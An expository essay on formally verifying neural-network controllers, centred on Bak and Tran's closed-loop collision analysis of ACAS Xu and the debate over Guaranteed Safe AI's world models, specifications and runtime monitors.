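The ten ACAS Xu properties describe single advisories, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. An open-loop check covers only the network, while a closed-loop check also covers the system the network controls.

Proving Property 3 prevents no collision in the situation it describes. The property requires the network to advise a turn, in either direction, when an intruder is approaching head-on and less than a second away. Even a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. A near mid-air collision means a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will have one whatever the network advises. The property is still a reasonable check that the network has learned something sensible, although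 a turn in the wrong direction also satisfies it.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the complete system avoids collisions. They made the task as easy as they could:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The drone also keeps its speed and receives a new advisory every second.
- It follows each advisory immediately and exactly.
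- The sensors are perfect.

A real system has to cope with worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

The analysis runs backwards from the collisions, because a forward analysis would have to follow every possible encounter, and hardly any of them end in a collision. Bak and Tran also round the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. All the states in one grid cell give the network the same input, so a single run determines its advisory for the whole cell. The method therefore doesn't need to bound any ReLUs, and it works for a network of any size or type.

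The search for one set of collision states goes as follows:

1. Assume a last advisory, for example "strong left". During one second of a steady turn the motion is linear, so multiplying by one matrix gives exactly the states from which that advisory leads to the collision.
2. Divide these earlier states into grid cells and run the network on each cell. The choice of network depends on the advisory before that, so repeat this for all five possibilities.
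3. Discard the cells where the network would not have advised "strong left". The others are states from which the system really does steer into the collision.
4. Go back another second from each remaining cell, and continue.

If no cells remain, nothing leads to that collision. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, it has found a complete encounter, because the system becomes active only within that distance.

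A grid with spacings of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 sets of collision states to start from. The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Rounding might have caused the encounter, so Bak and Tran replayed it with the original networks and no rounding. The aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other. When a replay was safe, they halved one of the grid's spacings and searched again.

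They describe four of the encounters:

- A slow drone meets a fast intruder. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the drone can't get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix this.
- The intruder approaches from behind, and the drone is already moving away from its path. The system turns the drone back into the path and causes a collision that would not have happened without it.
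- The drone flies at 964 feet per second, close to its maximum of 1,200, and the aircraft start out 75 seconds from losing vertical separation.
- The intruder flies at only 390 feet per second, and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right".

In the last encounter, the switch comes as the intruder's direction, measured from the drone's nose, passes from −π to π. Both numbers mean "directly behind", so the intruder has hardly moved, but the network's input has jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

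Simulation had not made these faults clear. Engineers had simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and found a near mid-air collision in about one in 10,000, but nobody could tell whether the noise or the networks caused the collisions. Bak and Tran repeated the simulations without noise, in batches of 1.5 million random encounters. Batches averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft flew at the same altitude, nearly all with a slow drone and a fast intruder, and 0.07 when altitude changed. In 150 million simulations with changing altitude, the fastest drone in a collision flew at 343 feet per second, far below the 964 that the backward search found.

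### What the closed-loop proof assumes

Bak and Tran did prove that the system with rounded inputs has no collisions in part of the operating range, when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The system was unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

A collision found under these favourable assumptions still counts against the real networks, since an intruder may well fly straight, but the proof doesn't cover an intruder that turns. The proof also applies to the original networks only if engineers install the rounding step with them. Bak and Tran suggest that engineers might want to, because the system would then behave like a large table that anyone can check.

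The model also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between two checks. The search would probably find a nearly identical encounter that begins a fraction of a second earlier, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Bak and Tran say that suitably enlarging the initial sets would extend the analysis to continuous time.

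### From network property to program property

In the three-step argument of Cordeiro and colleagues, the network's property is only the start. A program works with objects that have a meaning, such as aircraft and turns. An embedding function e turns them into the numbers that the network f receives, and an unembedding function u turns the network's output back into something meaningful. For ACAS Xu, e computes distances and angles from the aircraft's positions, and u picks the advisory with the lowest score. The combination u(f(e(x))) is what they call the solution, and the surrounding program uses it to fly the aircraft. Stated exactly, the steps are:

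1. The network f has the network property.
2. For any network g with the network property, u(g(e(x))) has the solution property.
3. For any solution with the solution property, the whole program has the program property.

Only the first step involves the trained weights, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the other two. The ACAS Xu results show why the third step is needed. Properties 3 and 4 held on all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues checked, including every network for aircraft at the same altitude, yet the same-altitude networks still allowed collisions. These two properties are therefore not enough to prove that flight is safe. A stronger network property might be enough, but someone has to find it. Bak and Tran avoided the problem by analysing the networks and the flight together, which was possible because the networks have so few inputs.

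The second step has to cross what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. The program's property is about meaningful objects, while the network's is about lists of real numbers, most of which don't correspond to any object. Their example is an input with the values "Yes" and "No", which the program encodes as 0 and 1. An exact query would require "x = 0 or x = 1", but each "or" makes verification take much more computation, and ten such inputs give 1,024 combinations. People therefore usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also allows values such as 0.97 that mean neither "Yes" nor "No".

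A proof for the whole interval is still valid for "Yes" and "No", since it covers both. But the verifier may return a counterexample at 0.97, which no user could enter, and the developers may then spend time repairing a network that works.

Other mistakes in the embedding do lead to false assurance. Suppose a program divides every distance by 60,000 before passing it to the network, and an engineer who wants to cover intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away writes those numbers into the query instead of 0.025 to 0.03. The verifier may then prove the property for intruders 90 to 108 million feet away, and the engineer could not tell from the verdict that the range was wrong.

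### What a property language can catch

Such mistakes are easy to make in the older versions of VNN-LIB, the competition's query language. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a local robustness property takes one line in mathematics but a couple of thousand in VNN-LIB, because every pixel needs its own bounds. A query can refer to only one network and can't mention the program's original quantities. These versions also have no formal definition, so nobody can prove that a tool reads a query correctly.

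VNN-LIB 2.0 adds explicit number types, but its queries are still written in terms of the network, not the program that uses it. Vehicle and CAISAR let people write properties at a higher level, then translate them into queries for existing verifiers.

In Vehicle, an engineer can define an image as a 28 × 28 grid of numbers and a valid image as one whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1. The engineer can then state robustness almost as a textbook would: for every perturbation of at most ε per pixel that leaves the image valid, the network gives the right label. The compiler negates the property, writes the long query and checks that the sizes match. Such a check would catch an inconsistency in Cordeiro and colleagues' own paper, which describes an image data set as having 792 inputs in the VNN-LIB example but 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 inputs, in the Vehicle version.

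Vehicle also lets the engineer include the embedding functions in the specification, so the compiler can convert 1,500 feet into 0.025. It can pass the proved property to the proof assistant Agda, where people can finish the proof about the whole program. Of the tools that Cordeiro and colleagues compare, only Vehicle addresses the embedding gap.

CAISAR connects to many more verifiers than Vehicle, can combine several of them, and supports properties that compare two networks. Both languages can read a data set directly, which matters because most robustness properties refer to particular images. But CAISAR's types can't include the dimensions of an input, so it can't rule out a size mismatch the way Vehicle does.

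These languages help when two parts of a specification disagree, but not when the specification is consistent and wrong. If an engineer changes ε from 0.1 to 0.4, the Vehicle program still compiles, and only people looking at the images can tell that some 8s have become 3s. Similarly, property 3 is well formed in any of these languages, and it took an analysis of whole flights to show how little it guarantees.

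Cordeiro and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the inputs. A specification should cover the inputs the network will receive in use, but usually nobody can define this set mathematically, so people approximate it by small regions around the training examples. How good the approximation is depends on facts that engineers can learn from trials, such as how quickly pilots follow an advisory and how noisy the sensors are. Simulations with realistic manoeuvres can expose dangers that a simple flight model leaves out, though they may miss rare ones. Someone who understands the task also has to judge what a counterexample means, as when Katz and colleagues accepted 35 violations of property 2 as harmless.

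### Proofs that need a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to extend proofs to far more general AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they propose that every safety-critical system should come with a quantitative guarantee. This requires three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Bak and Tran's equations of motion are a small world model, and their 500-foot limit is a safety specification.

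A world model allows a proof to be about outcomes. Without one, a verifier can show that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" for certain inputs, but it cannot show that nobody gets hurt. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low. Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. At the top are specifications that hold in every possible world and so need no model.

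In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes that people write the specification and AI writes both the program and the proof. In the tests he reports, AI managed this for 27% of problems in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and newer models probably do better. Proofs that are easy to produce would remove many programming bugs. The remaining errors would then mostly be in the specification and the world model, which a proof does not check.

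Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects in the 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem. Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world well enough, and he would rather people spent that time analysing the threats directly. An error in the model is also hard to notice, because the proof is still valid and passes every check. For ACAS Xu, the model of flight was a few lines of textbook geometry, and it still took until 2022 to show that the networks themselves caused collisions.

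Andrew Dickson makes a related argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), using the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved that the software had no internal faults of certain kinds. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk on Mars missions, and the proof did not cover the rest. Dickson expects the most important threats to be too complex to model. For example, a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells.

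Martinez Suñe replies that Dickson describes the proposal unfairly, because the proposal doesn't promise a failure rate of zero. The specification can allow a small probability of harm.

### The authors' reply

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this is about 90%.

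The formula is correct, but ε has to come from outside the proof, and the estimate won't include errors that nobody has noticed. An error rate measured on ordinary plans could also be much too low when a capable AI searches for plans that the verifier will accept, because the search may find exactly those dangerous plans that the model wrongly approves. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this danger for specifications and cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The same danger seems to apply equally to world models.

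They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This doesn't show that people could audit such a model. They concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and understandable. To model people, they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

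Nora Ammann, another co-author, develops this idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model doesn't have to be exact as long as its statements are true. For example, it can put an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature. Bound propagation relies on the same principle and has the same weakness, since loose bounds prove little. In an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, one critic considers an AI that writes software. A cautious model that can't distinguish safe code from code with a hidden vulnerability has to reject all the code, so the critic concludes that the model would need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI. A defender answers that engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake without modelling the climate, so a narrow specification needs only a narrow model.

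The third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write one. Readers of Bak and Tran's paper can see that they check for collisions once a second and can ask whether that is often enough, but readers can't examine assumptions that nobody thought to write down.

In the debate about DNA synthesis, for example, Dickson argues that predicting whether a sequence is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann suggests a much simpler and deliberately cautious test, which checks whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, which she accepts. But a proof based only on cell entry would miss another route to harm that Dickson mentions, in which someone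 uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into human DNA. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, also a co-author, avoids such predictions altogether by proposing that the synthesis machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. A proof can then establish that the machine follows the list, while the board remains responsible for what is on it.

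Dalrymple and colleagues add a safeguard for errors that get past all this. A monitor compares the model's predictions with what actually happens, and a simpler backup controller takes over when they disagree. The guarantee can also cover only a short period, after which the system needs a new proof or shuts down. Monitoring is useful even with a proof, because the proof assumes that the model is accurate and the monitor tests that assumption. One commenter on Ammann's post calls monitoring an excellent idea but goes too far in saying that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

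How much a monitor helps depends on whether the error shows up in time. In a power grid, sensors can detect an unexpected load, and operators often have a safe state to return to. Ammann considers electrical grids and supply chains good candidates for this approach, but considers chatbots poor ones because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. In the ACAS Xu encounter from behind, however, both aircraft could move exactly as the model predicts until they collide, so a monitor that only compared predicted and actual positions would raise no alarm. If a laboratory releases a pathogen that the model classified as harmless, the error may not show up until someone is infected.
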